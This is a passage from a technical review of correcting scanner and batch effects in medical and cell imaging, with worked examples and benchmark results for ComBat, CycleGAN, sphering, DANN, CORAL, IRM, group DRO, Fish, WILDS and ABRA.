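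Colour correction also leaves much of the site's signature in place, as Howard and colleagues found with slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

### ComBat

ComBat corrects features instead of pixels. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic developed it for gene-activity data in 2007. A version for brain imaging has since come into wide use, according to Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, for measurements such as the thickness of the cortex. For feature $v$ of subject $j$ at site $d$, the model is

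$$h_{djv} = \alpha_v + \mathbf{c}_{dj}^\top\boldsymbol{\beta}_v + \gamma_{dv} + \delta_{dv}\,\varepsilon_{djv}.$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the overall mean, $\mathbf{c}_{dj}$ lists known traits such as age and sex, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}_v$ holds their effects. Each site adds a shift $\gamma_{dv}$ and multiplies the remaining variation $\varepsilon_{djv}$ by a scale $\delta_{dv}$. Once software has estimated these quantities, the corrected value is

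$$h^*_{djv} = \frac{h_{djv} - \hat\alpha_v - \mathbf{c}_{dj}^\top\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}_v - \gamma^*_{dv}}{\delta^*_{dv}} + \hat\alpha_v + \mathbf{c}_{dj}^\top\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}_v.$$

For example, suppose the expected cortical thickness for someone of a given age and sex is 2.4 mm, and the site has a shift of 0.2 mm and a scale of 1.5. A measurement of 2.9 mm becomes $(2.9 - 2.4 - 0.2)/1.5 + 2.4 = 2.6$ mm.

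A site with few subjects gives unreliable estimates, so ComBat pools information across features, on the assumption that a scanner affects many of them in similar ways. It puts the features in common units, estimates a separate shift $\hat\gamma_{dv}$ for each, and treats these shifts as draws from a bell curve with mean $\bar\gamma_d$ and variance $\tau_d^2$. It then pulls each estimate towards the mean:

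$$\gamma^*_{dv} = w\,\hat\gamma_{dv} + (1-w)\,\bar\gamma_d, \qquad w = \frac{n_d\tau_d^2}{n_d\tau_d^2 + \delta_{dv}^2},$$

where $n_d$ is the number of subjects. Suppose one feature has an estimated shift of 1.0, the average over features is 0.4, $\tau_d^2$ is 0.04 and $\delta_{dv}$ is 1. With 10 subjects the shift becomes 0.57, and with 100 it becomes 0.88. ComBat pools the scales in a similar way.

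ComBat cannot correct the first patient from a new hospital, because it has no estimate of that hospital's shift. Estimating the shift requires a group of subjects scanned with the settings the hospital will go on using, along with their age, sex and any other traits in the model. The developer should keep $\hat\alpha_v$ and $\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}_v$ fixed at their values from the training sites, since refitting them would also change the features of the training patients. If the new group has more disease than the training sites and the model omits diagnosis, ComBat attributes part of the disease effect to the scanner. Including diagnosis requires the diagnoses that the disease model is supposed to predict, and in a test it would leak them into the features.

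ComBat also matches only the mean and spread of each feature. Two features might rise together on one scanner and move in opposite directions on another, and a network could still use that to tell the scanners apart. (The photoacoustic correction left the devices just as recognisable, and a later section covers the correction of pathology embeddings.)

### When the scanner and the disease coincide

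Suppose scanner A has imaged only healthy people, who average 10 on some feature, and scanner B only diseased people, who average 13. The disease accounts for 2 points of the difference and the scanner for 1. Subtracting 3 from every scanner B value makes the averages equal, but it removes the disease's effect along with the scanner's.

Subtracting 1 would be correct, but the data cannot establish this, because a disease effect of 3 with no scanner effect would give the same averages, as would a scanner effect of 3 with no disease effect. Adding diagnosis to ComBat's traits does not help, because diagnosis and scanner are the same column of numbers. Only new measurements can separate the two effects. If some healthy volunteers average 11 on scanner B, the scanner effect must be 1 and the disease effect 2.

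If both scanners have imaged some diseased and some healthy people, the effects of scanner and disease can be separated, but equalising the scanners' means is still wrong. Suppose healthy people average 10 on scanner A, scanner B adds 1 and the disease adds 2. Each scanner has imaged the same number of people, and 10% of those on A and 90% of those on B have the disease. The averages are then 10.2 and 12.8, so equalising them subtracts 2.6 from B's measurements instead of 1. The difference between all diseased and all healthy people then comes out as 0.72 instead of 2. A model that includes diagnosis can recover both effects by comparing diseased and healthy people on the same scanner, but its estimates depend heavily on the few diseased people on A and the few healthy people on B.

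### Image translation

Image translation uses a network to redraw a scan as if another machine had made it. Many such methods use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks with opposing goals. The generator converts images from domain A to the style of domain B, and the discriminator learns to tell the converted images from real ones. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. Few patients have scans from both machines, so CycleGAN, a popular version, learns from unpaired images. It adds a second generator for the return trip and a penalty for failing to recover the original image $a$:

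$$\bigl|f_{BA}(f_{AB}(a)) - a\bigr|.$$

The generator learns to match the whole distribution of images in B, including how common disease is there. If B's training images contain no tumours, a tumour marks an image as converted, so the generator can lower its loss by removing it. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed this with synthetic brain scans converted from FLAIR to T1-weighted images. Half the source images had tumours, and the researchers varied the share in the target set from 0 to 100%. A separate classifier with 80% accuracy then checked 300 converted test images for tumours. As the share of target images with tumours rose, the classifier found tumours in more of CycleGAN's output, although the test images were the same each time.

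Cohen and colleagues also trained a network on paired images to minimise only the pixel-by-pixel error. This network was affected least and failed mainly when its training images contained no tumours. They advise against using translated images for diagnosis without a way to verify them, but do not object to using them as extra training data.

The return penalty does not prevent these errors. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review, describes evidence that CycleGAN's generator learned to hide features of the original in the converted image. The second generator could therefore restore a tumour that no radiologist would see in the converted image. The review suggests an extra penalty for changes inside lesions that experts have outlined, but this cannot protect lesions that nobody has outlined.

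Results can also vary from one training run to the next. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) used CycleGAN to convert scans of a benign tumour near the ear from one type of MRI to another. The tumours had weaker contrast than in real scans, and their appearance varied unacceptably between runs with identical settings. A hospital would therefore need to recheck a translation model after any retraining.

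Newer methods try to separate anatomy from the scanner's style. HACA3, a method for brain MRI, uses separate encoders for anatomy, contrast and image quality, and makes a new image by combining one scan's anatomy with another's contrast. Hays and colleagues trained an improved version on 996 people from 132 scanners, up from 21 scanners for the original. The improved version can fill in a part of the head that lies outside one scan, but only if another scan of the same person shows it. Hays and colleagues also cite two independent comparisons in which the original HACA3 did better than the brain-imaging version of ComBat.

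Simulation can supply the paired images that hospitals lack. *Virtual Imaging-Guided Harmonization of Chest X-rays Using a Generative Adversarial Neural Network* (Zarei, Abadi and colleagues, 2026) trained a GAN entirely on simulated X-rays, each paired with a version free of noise and vendor processing. The correct output is therefore known for every training image, but the method relies on the simulator's realism.

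*AI normalization tool restores cross-scanner X-ray accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a paper in *Scientific Reports* about HINT-Net, a single generator that converts X-rays to the style of any of several scanners. In a test with tuberculosis X-rays from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in the United States, HINT-Net raised one classifier's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.91 and another's from 0.78 to 0.97.

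These gains are large, but their cause is unclear from the summary. The archives have different patients as well as different scanners. The summary also gives a drop from 0.95 to 0.73 for the same pair of archives, which matches neither starting point. For image quality, the strongest results come from artificial changes in brightness, where the correct output is known exactly. Yesil concludes that correcting the images works better than retraining a classifier for every clinic, but reports no retrained classifier for comparison.

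### Cell Painting and its control wells

In cell microscopy, the control wells on each plate partly protect against the confounded case. Cell Painting is the most widely used test of how drugs or genetic changes alter a cell's appearance. Six fluorescent dyes, photographed in five colour channels, mark eight parts of the cell, including the nucleus, the mitochondria and the internal skeleton. Software turns the images of each well into a list of numbers called a profile. An unknown compound whose profile resembles that of a known drug may work in the same way.

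The classical software, CellProfiler, outlines each cell and computes more than a thousand predefined measurements of its size, shape, brightness and texture. Neural networks produce embeddings instead. In both kinds of profile, batch effects can be larger than a drug's effect.

Sphering, also called whitening, uses the control wells to estimate which variation is technical. Let $\boldsymbol\mu$ be the mean profile of the controls and $\Sigma$ their covariance, which records how the features vary together. Each profile $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

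$$\mathbf{h}' = (\Sigma + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1/2}(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol\mu),$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the controls vary by 4 units in brightness and 0.5 in nuclear shape, independently of each other, and a drug changes brightness by 4 and shape by 1. With $\lambda$ near 0, the changes become 1 and 2, so the drug's effect on shape now stands out.

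Sphering relies on having enough controls and on those controls varying only for technical reasons. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* recommends at least nine control wells. Nine wells can vary in at most eight independent directions, so a profile with hundreds of features needs controls pooled from many plates or a larger $\lambda$. Sphering also shrinks any real drug effect that resembles the technical variation, and can amplify noise in directions where the controls barely differ.

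Alignment methods use the treated wells too. Harmony, which comes from single-cell genetics, groups similar profiles into clusters and moves each batch's members towards the cluster's common centre, repeating both steps until the batches mix. It works best when the batches contain similar treatments. Another approach trains the network itself to align replicates. *Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images* (Yu, 2025) presents MICON, which pulls together the embeddings of images that show the same compound, often from different batches. It pushes them away from images of other compounds and of untreated controls on the same plate. Those controls share the plate's technical signature but not the drug's effect, so encoding the signature does little to lower the training loss.

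Plates and conditions can still be confounded in real experiments. In one public dataset, each plate was closely tied to a single condition, such as one cell line at one time point. In *MorphoCLIP*, Ilyosbekov, Gajjar and Jin (2026) note that subtracting each plate's mean would erase the differences between conditions. They instead subtracted only the plate's offset from the average of all plates with the same condition. If two plates from one condition average 10 and 12 and two from another average 20 and 22, the corrected averages are 11, 11, 21 and 21. This preserves the differences between conditions, but it did not consistently improve the search for matching treatments.

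### What MorphoHELM found

*MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) tests how robust Cell Painting profiles are to increasingly severe batch effects. The benchmark searches for the profiles most similar to that of a given treatment and restricts which wells the search can return.

| Level | Wells left out of the search | Variation the profile must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | none | none in particular |
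| Not same batch | those from the same batch | differences between runs |
| Not same source | those from the same institution | different microscopes and laboratories |
| Not same layout | those in the same plate position | effects of position on the plate |

Earlier results on RxRx1, a dataset of genetic changes, show why the restrictions matter. Models first reached accuracies above 80%, but they reached only about 40% on a later version that held out whole batches.

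All methods did worse as the restrictions tightened. Fewer than 5% of searches of other institutions' data for drugs with the same mechanism gave a significant result, which is no better than chance. Finding the same compound again was easier. Among 301 compounds with strong effects, even the weakest models did about ten times better under the tightest restrictions than a random guess, which is right 0.33% of the time. For these compounds, a change of plate position reduced performance more than a change of institution.

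In this replicate search, CellProfiler's features beat the learned embeddings in most settings. Standard post-processing explains much of the result. Hayir and colleagues first scaled every feature within each plate. They then reduced every method's profile to 64 numbers using principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with a smaller set of uncorrelated ones. They then standardised these numbers within each plate, using the median and a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect.

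CellProfiler benefits most because its raw features are highly redundant. If 20 features all measure cell size and one measures texture, size dominates any comparison of the raw profiles. Principal component analysis merges the 20 into one number, and the last step gives that number the same spread as the others. Learned embeddings are already more compact. Without principal component analysis, they were much more competitive with CellProfiler and sometimes outperformed it. Noise also matters more in replicate search, which compares single wells, than in the other tasks, which average several.

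CellProfiler's lead in the ranking is uncertain. When the researchers resampled batches and institutions, its interval overlapped with those of the best two learned methods in most settings. Both of those networks were trained on everyday photographs, and one of them, DINOv2, generally beat the networks trained on microscope images. Yu reports that MICON significantly outperforms CellProfiler, including across institutions, but MorphoHELM did not include MICON. MICON's training on replicates from many sources could explain the different result.

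Adding sphering to the pipeline usually made performance worse. It sometimes helped with averaged profiles but tended to make individual replicates harder to find, probably because the technical variation overlapped with real drug effects.

### Checking the result

Harmonised images have to pass two tests. A classifier should no longer be able to identify the site from them, and predictions of the biology should be as accurate as before. Neither test is enough alone, because a blank image would pass the first and an unaltered image would pass the second.

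Avci and colleagues applied both tests to ten people who had been scanned on different scanners, using age predicted from brain scans as the biological measure. They also compared each harmonised scan with a real scan of the same person on the target scanner. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) tested whether harmonisation improved age prediction on a scanner that was new to the model.

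The developer should train a new site classifier on the harmonised images. A classifier trained on the original images may fail on the harmonised ones only because they differ from its training data, even if they still contain the site's signature. As in the earlier shortcut tests, the developer should run the new classifier separately on images from diseased and healthy patients.

Age is a convenient measure because every patient's age is on record, but a harmonisation method could preserve the signs of age in an image while erasing small lesions. Measures of image similarity can also miss this failure, because a lesion 5 mm across takes up about 65 cubic millimetres, or roughly 0.005% of a brain, and its disappearance hardly changes an average over the whole image. The 14 travelling subjects recruited by Hays and colleagues included nine people with multiple sclerosis, and scans like theirs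 allow a stricter check. An expert can outline the lesions in the real and harmonised images without knowing which is which, then count those that have vanished or appeared.

Scores that combine batch removal with preservation of biological signal also need a control. Hayir and colleagues examined one such score, on which the alignment method scVI got 0.33 and a simpler baseline got 0.29. When they shuffled the treatment labels, which destroys the biological information, scVI still led by 0.02 to 0.03, so most of its apparent advantage was unrelated to the drugs.

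The last check is to run the disease model at held-out sites with and without harmonisation. The developer should fit the harmonisation using only the images and patient details that a new hospital could supply before using the model. The held-out sites should include some where disease is much rarer or more common than in the training data.

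## Training a model to ignore the site

Harmonisation changes the images or features before the disease model uses them. A developer can instead leave the images alone and change the training objective, so that the network relies less on whatever differs between sites. The five methods below all need training images from at least two domains, with each image labelled by its domain, such as its hospital or plate.

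### Five objectives

The network has a part $\phi$ that turns an image $x$ into an embedding $h = \phi(x)$ and a final part $g$ that computes the prediction from $h$. Let $R_d$ be the average loss on site $d$, where the loss is the measure of error that training reduces. With $K$ sites of equal size, ordinary training minimises $\frac1K\sum_d R_d$. Each method in this section adds a term to this average or replaces it.

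Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016, add a second classifier $c$ that predicts the site from the embedding:

$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\;\max_{c}\;\;\frac1K\sum_d R_d \;-\; \lambda\,L_{\text{site}}(c,\phi).$$

Training adjusts the site classifier $c$ to lower the site loss, $L_{\text{site}}$, and adjusts $\phi$ to raise it. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to raising the site loss relative to predicting disease accurately. With two sites of equal size, a site classifier that can only guess has a loss of about 0.69. Suppose the site loss is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Removing the site information from the embedding would subtract 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.30, from the whole objective, so the objective would fall overall unless the disease loss rose by more than that. The site classifier may also fail because it is weak or badly trained, so,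 as with harmonised images, the developer should train a fresh one on the finished embeddings before concluding that the signature has gone.

CORAL (short for correlation alignment), by Sun and Saenko, uses a fixed measure of difference instead of a second classifier. A common version compares the mean $\mu_d$ and covariance $C_d$ of the embeddings for every pair of sites:

$$\frac1K\sum_d R_d + \lambda\sum_{d<e}\Bigl(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_e\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_e\rVert_F^2\Bigr).$$

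Unlike ComBat, CORAL also matches how features vary together. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5 on one scanner and −0.5 on the other, the covariance term equals 2. But features from two scanners can have the same mean and covariance and differ in the shape of their distributions, so a site classifier may still tell the scanners apart.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), by Arjovsky and colleagues, allows the embeddings to differ between sites. It requires instead that one final classifier be the best choice at every site:

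$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\sum_d R_d(g\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g\in\arg\min_{g'}R_d(g'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } d.$$

In the earlier brightness example, the best cutoff between tumour and normal nuclei is 110 on the first scanner and 150 on the second, so brightness fails this requirement. A nucleus's brightness relative to its surroundings passes, because the second scanner adds 40 to both. Solving the problem exactly is impractical, so the usual version multiplies the network's score by a number $w$ and penalises the slope of each site's loss at $w = 1$:

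$$\sum_d\Bigl(R_d+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_w R_d(w\cdot g\circ\phi)\big|_{w=1}\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

A slope of zero means that making the scores slightly more or less extreme would not improve the predictions for that site. This is a much weaker condition than the original.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss at the worst site:

$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\;\max_d\;R_d.$$

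Suppose one network has losses of 0.20 and 0.60 at two sites, and another has 0.40 and 0.45. The first is better under ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss (0.40 against 0.425), but the second is better under group DRO, which minimizes the worst loss (0.45 against 0.60). Group DRO keeps a weight for each site and multiplies it by $e^{\eta R_d}$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.01$ and losses that stay at 0.20 and 0.60, the harder site has 88% of the weight after 500 steps. The extra weight is useful if the site is hard because it supplied few images. If its images are blurred or its labels are unreliable, most of the training effort goes into errors that no network could avoid.

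Fish, introduced in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), rewards agreement between the sites' gradients. The gradient $\nabla R_d$ is the direction in weight space in which site $d$'s loss rises fastest, so training moves against it. The objective is

$$\frac1K\sum_d R_d-\gamma\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{d<e}\nabla R_d\cdot\nabla R_e.$$

A small gradient step on site A's loss $R_A$, with step size $\eta$, changes site B's loss $R_B$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla R_A\cdot\nabla R_B$. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their dot product is 3, so the step also lowers B's loss. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the dot product is −8, so the step raises B's loss. Gradients should conflict in this way more often when the network is learning one hospital's noise pattern than when it is learning anatomy.

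Optimising this product directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network. Fish approximates this optimisation by copying the network, training the copy briefly on one site after another, and moving the original weights part of the way towards the copy's. In the Fish experiments, the gradient product, normalised by the gradients' lengths, fell steadily during ordinary training.

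### The Ben-David bound

The usual theoretical argument for making embeddings alike comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues. For a yes-or-no task, let $R_{\text{train}}(g)$ and $R_{\text{new}}(g)$ be the share of wrong answers at the training site and the new one. Then every classifier $g$ in the family under consideration satisfies

$$R_{\text{new}}(g)\;\le\;R_{\text{train}}(g)+D+J,$$

$$D=\max_{g',\,g''}\bigl|P_{\text{train}}(g'\neq g'')-P_{\text{new}}(g'\neq g'')\bigr|,\qquad J=\min_{g'}\bigl[R_{\text{train}}(g')+R_{\text{new}}(g')\bigr].$$

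The first term is the error that an ordinary in-distribution test measures. The second, $D$, is the largest difference between the sites in how often two classifiers disagree. A developer can estimate it using unlabelled images from the new site. The third, $J$, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both sites. Estimating $J$ would require labels from the new site. If the two hospitals grade the same image differently, $J$ cannot be zero.

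DANN and CORAL reduce $D$, or something close to it, between the training sites. The bound shows two weaknesses in this approach. First, making the embeddings from three known hospitals alike does not ensure that those from a fourth will resemble them. Second, $D$ and $J$ both depend on the embedding, so a change that lowers $D$ can raise $J$ by as much or more.

### When disease is more common at one site

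Differences in prevalence cause this problem. In the earlier example, 500 of 1,000 patients at hospital A and 50 of 1,000 at hospital B have the disease. A perfect embedding could be a single number that is 1 for every diseased patient and 0 for every healthy one, whatever the scanner. Its mean would be 0.50 at A and 0.05 at B, so CORAL would penalise it. DANN would also penalise it, because the number helps to predict the hospital.

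If training forces the embedding to have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses it must flag the same share $q$ of patients at each. It is then wrong for at least a share $|0.50-q|$ of A's patients and $|q-0.05|$ of B's. These shares add up to at least 0.45 for every value of $q$, so at least 450 of the 2,000 patients get a wrong answer, compared with none using the original embedding.

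The bound does not improve either. With A as the training site and B as the new one, the perfect embedding has a $D$ of 0.45, because a classifier that flags the diseased patients and one that flags nobody disagree on 50% of A's patients and 5% of B's. The other two terms are zero, so the bound is 0.45. After equalising, $D$ is zero but $J$ is at least 0.45, so the bound is no lower. The bound was too pessimistic before equalising, when the true error was zero, but afterwards the classifier does make errors.

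One remedy is to compare the sites within each class, matching A's diseased patients to B's and A's healthy patients to B's. The perfect embedding then incurs no penalty. Another is to apply the weights from "Widening the training data" first, so that both hospitals have the same weighted disease rate. Both remedies need labels from every site, and neither works if one hospital has only healthy patients.

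The perfect embedding satisfies IRM's condition, since the same cutoff is best at both hospitals. Realistic embeddings are a problem for IRM because, when the visible evidence leaves some doubt, the odds of disease for the same image are 19 times higher at A than at B. The best final classifier then differs between the hospitals even if $\phi$ has removed every trace of the scanner. Weighting the patients solves this problem too.

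### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test of these methods on realistic data in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets. They chose datasets on which ordinary training lost a lot of performance, so the losses are larger than they would be on randomly chosen tasks. Two of the ten datasets concern laboratory conditions.

In Camelyon17, a model predicts whether the centre of a small square of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. The squares come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained on about 302,000 squares from three hospitals, chose settings using a fourth and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its tissue looked the most distinctive.

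In RxRx1, a model must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received. A random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time. The company Recursion ran the same experiment in 51 separate batches, with four types of human cell. Koh and colleagues trained on 33 batches, used four to choose settings, and tested on the other 14.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "familiar" columns come from new images of the training slides or batches.

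| Method | Camelyon17, familiar | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital | RxRx1, familiar | New batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 | 34.0 | 28.4 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 | 28.1 | 23.0 |

With ordinary training, accuracy was 22.9 points lower at the fifth hospital than at the training hospitals. The two figures come from different test images, so harder images at the fifth hospital could explain part of the drop. Koh and colleagues tested this by moving one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which removed about two fifths of the errors, so harder images cannot be the whole explanation. For RxRx1, they replaced some training images with images from the test batches, keeping the training set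 the same size, and accuracy rose from 29.9% to 39.8%. This 9.9-point gap is a better estimate of the batch effect than the 6.0 points in the table, which compares familiar and new batches with slightly different mixes of cell type.

None of the three special methods beat ordinary training on either test set. On Camelyon17, each figure is an average of ten training runs, which varied a lot. CORAL scored 10.8 points below ordinary training, a gap of more than three standard errors, while group DRO's gap of 1.9 points could easily be chance. CORAL may have done worse because 30 slides from three hospitals vary too little to show which features will stay stable at a fifth hospital. Unequal prevalence cannot be the reason, because half of each hospital's squares contain tumour.

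On RxRx1, all three methods were clearly worse. IRM reached only 9.9% on familiar batches, so the penalty had largely prevented the network from learning the task. Every batch contains nearly every treatment, so the classes are balanced here too, but each batch contains only one of the four cell types. Making all batches look alike therefore removes differences between cell types. Koh and colleagues add that batch effects often act through biology. A richer growth medium makes cells multiply, and so does a treatment that switches on growth genes, so a method that suppresses the effect of the medium can also suppress the effect of the treatment.

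Accuracy well above 30% is possible in these experiments. In an earlier public contest on the same data, the leading teams came close to 100% on the held-out batches. They had larger images with more colour channels, used bigger networks, and exploited the labels of the control wells and the regular layout of the plates.

The special methods clearly helped on only one of the ten datasets, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. Every group in that test also appeared in training, but some were rare, which is the problem group DRO was designed to address. A new hospital is a different problem because it does not appear in the training data at all.

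These results are now several years old. The Camelyon17 networks started from random weights, and the main comparison excluded colour augmentation, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge can close the gap on a similar dataset. (A later section covers training on unlabelled images from WILDS.)

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with DomainBed, a collection of image datasets where a network might, for example, train on photographs and then classify cartoons. They tuned ordinary training as carefully as the special methods and found it hard to beat. *Fishr*, which introduced another method based on gradients, also reports that existing approaches had shown no consistent benefit in controlled evaluations.

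Tuning matters so much because every penalty has a strength, such as $\lambda$, which the developer has to choose without labelled images from the site where the model will be used. There are two ways to do this. One is to compare accuracy on held-out images from the training sites. This tends to favour a weak penalty, since a strong one usually lowers accuracy at those sites, and the resulting model may hardly differ from one trained in the ordinary way. The other is to leave out one training site and compare accuracy there. This is a closer test of how the model will perform at a new site, but the strength it selects depends on which site is left out.

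On Camelyon17, CORAL and IRM were each 1.3 points more accurate than ordinary training at the fourth hospital, so a developer would have picked one of them, but at the fifth hospital they were 10.8 and 6.1 points less accurate. For both methods, the search had also selected the weakest penalty available. Ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting point varied widely in accuracy at the fifth hospital, and their accuracy at the fourth poorly predicted which would do well.

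In DomainBed, choosing settings on familiar sites gave higher accuracy on new sites than choosing them on a left-out site. In WILDS, using a left-out site worked as well or better. On Camelyon17, for example, Koh and colleagues got 70.3% accuracy at the fifth hospital when they chose settings on a left-out hospital, and 65.8% when they chose them on the training hospitals. They suggest that the number of domains may explain why the two benchmarks gave different results, because DomainBed's datasets have few domains and these can differ greatly from one another.

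A developer with five sites can reduce the dependence on any single one with nested tests. The developer holds out one site for the final test, then holds out each of the other four in turn and chooses the $\lambda$ with the best average result across those four. This is repeated with each site as the final test. With four values of $\lambda$, including zero, and three random starts, it takes 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 training runs, not counting those for the final networks. Some developers instead tune on labelled images from the test site and report the result as generalisation. If they have such images, they should compare the method with adding them to the training set.

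*Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 algorithms on three tasks, using 7,560 runs. The best performers were stain augmentation and self-supervised learning, which trains on images without labels. Neither requires knowing which site an image came from.

### Prostate MRI and mammography in 2026

The most encouraging recent result comes from a paper in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine*, summarised by Yesil (2026) in *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy*. The paper compared six domain generalisation methods with ordinary training, holding out one domain at a time. The two tasks were grading the aggressiveness of prostate cancer on MRI scans from ProstateNet, a collection from many centres, and classifying breast density on mammograms from DMIST. On the prostate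 task, a method called Fish had the highest average AUROC on unfamiliar domains, 0.678, a statistically significant improvement over 0.613 for ordinary training. Yesil reports similar improvements for breast density.

According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), a founding member of the consortium behind the data, each prostate scan is labelled with a laboratory-confirmed cancer grade. This makes the result more convincing, because differences in how radiologists read the scans cannot account for the drop or the gain.

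Picking the best of six methods inflates the gain somewhat, as in the earlier example of ten models. But for chance alone to produce an average lead of 0.065, the measured differences would need independent errors with a standard deviation of about 0.05. So some of the gain is probably real, though it might well be smaller on other data.

An AUROC of 0.678 is also too low for most clinical uses. Two datasets cannot support Yesil's claim that domain generalisation is an essential prerequisite for commercial medical AI, particularly given the WILDS results. But Yesil is right that a gap between familiar and unfamiliar scanners remained and that hospitals still need to test locally.

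For breast density, a simpler correction may work as well. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) matched the brightness histogram of the breast alone, excluding the background, and tested the resulting classifiers on two outside datasets. Histogram matching significantly outperformed MixStyle, which mixes the feature statistics of different training images, and methods that alter the images' frequency content. This is a little surprising because dense tissue is bright, and histogram matching tends to equalise the amount of bright tissue. The comparison did not include Fish, so it does not show which of the two approaches is better.

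### ABRA and cell images

Researchers can train a network on exaggerated batch differences instead of removing those differences from the embedding. Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this with ABRA, which they describe in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*. They assume that a batch effect mostly changes the mean and spread of the network's internal features.

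Each training step uses images from a single plate. The software computes the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of every feature channel $c$ over those images, then shifts both by random amounts:

$$v' = (\sigma_c+\Delta\sigma_c)\,\frac{v-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+(\mu_c+\Delta\mu_c).$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so a value of 14 lies two standard deviations above the mean. If the software adds 1 to the mean and 0.5 to the standard deviation, the value becomes 2.5 × 2 + 11 = 16. It is still two standard deviations above the mean, but the whole plate looks different.

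Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the network stays fixed while the software adjusts the typical size of the shifts to make the loss as large as possible. In the second, the network learns to classify the cells despite these shifts. The first phase could destroy the differences between treatments, so Tong and colleagues add a loss that requires a margin between the embeddings of different treatments, and a penalty for differences between the predictions for shifted and unshifted features.

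ABRA achieved the best results so far on both RxRx1 and its WILDS version. It avoids CORAL's main weakness on these data, which is requiring batches with different cell types to look alike. It probably helps less when a batch effect changes the cells themselves, as crowding does, because shifting a channel's mean and spread imitates such changes poorly.

### Adding an objective to a pretrained network

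Large pretrained networks already tolerate some changes of stain and scanner, which raises the question of whether an invariance objective adds anything. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, tested this on microscope images of mouth tissue. Their objective, SICA, has three parts:

1. MixStyle, applied between the network's early layers.
2. A consistency term. The software recolours each image in two random ways, and the loss rises if the two versions get different embeddings or predictions.
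3. A term that matches the mean and covariance of the embeddings between sites, separately for cancer and normal tissue.

The second part compares an image with itself, so it works even if all the training data come from one site. The third part is CORAL, applied within each class to correct for unequal prevalence.

Hua and Zhou made five artificial centres by recolouring images from one public collection and held out each in turn. Among ten methods built on the same small network, SICA had the highest average AUROC, 0.906, but its lead over the strongest competitors was not statistically decisive. When they froze a pretrained pathology network and trained only the layers on top, adding the SICA objective raised the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.934.

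Hua and Zhou then tested every method on 150 patients from other institutions, and performance fell to chance for every method. They attribute this to scale, because the new images covered a different field of view, which recolouring cannot imitate. The artificial centres differed only in colour, so the consistency term could only teach the networks to tolerate changes in colour. Hua and Zhou warn against treating such a simulation as an estimate of performance in use. Their audit also found 28 identical images that the public collection had filed under both cancer and normal, and they removed these before rerunning the tests.

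### When the extra cost pays off

An invariance objective is worth trying when several sites have each supplied examples of every class, tests for shortcuts show that the model relies on the site, and balancing and augmentation have not solved the problem. It has to be compared with ordinary training that uses the same augmentation, pretrained network and number of tuning runs. Otherwise, any gain may come from the tuning.

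The developer should then compare the two networks at each held-out site. Suppose the objective changes the AUROC at five sites by +0.03, +0.02, −0.01, +0.04 and +0.01. The mean gain is 0.018, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.042 based on Student's $t$ distribution, so an improvement at four of the five sites is still compatible with no average benefit. With 20 sites and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.009 to 0.027. The developer should also check sensitivity and specificity at the fixed cutoff, because AUROC can improve even when the scores shift.

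If the hospital where the model will be used is known, labelling a few slides from it may be a better use of money than special training methods. On Camelyon17, adding one slide from the fifth hospital to the training data raised accuracy by about 12 points, while the best of the three special methods did no better than ordinary training.

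## Choosing and correcting a pretrained model

Many pathology systems fit a small classifier to embeddings from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has pretrained on many images, usually without labels. The stain and the scanner affect some foundation models' embeddings much more than others', so choosing a good model is one of the easiest remedies for distribution shift.

### Why pretraining can keep the site signature

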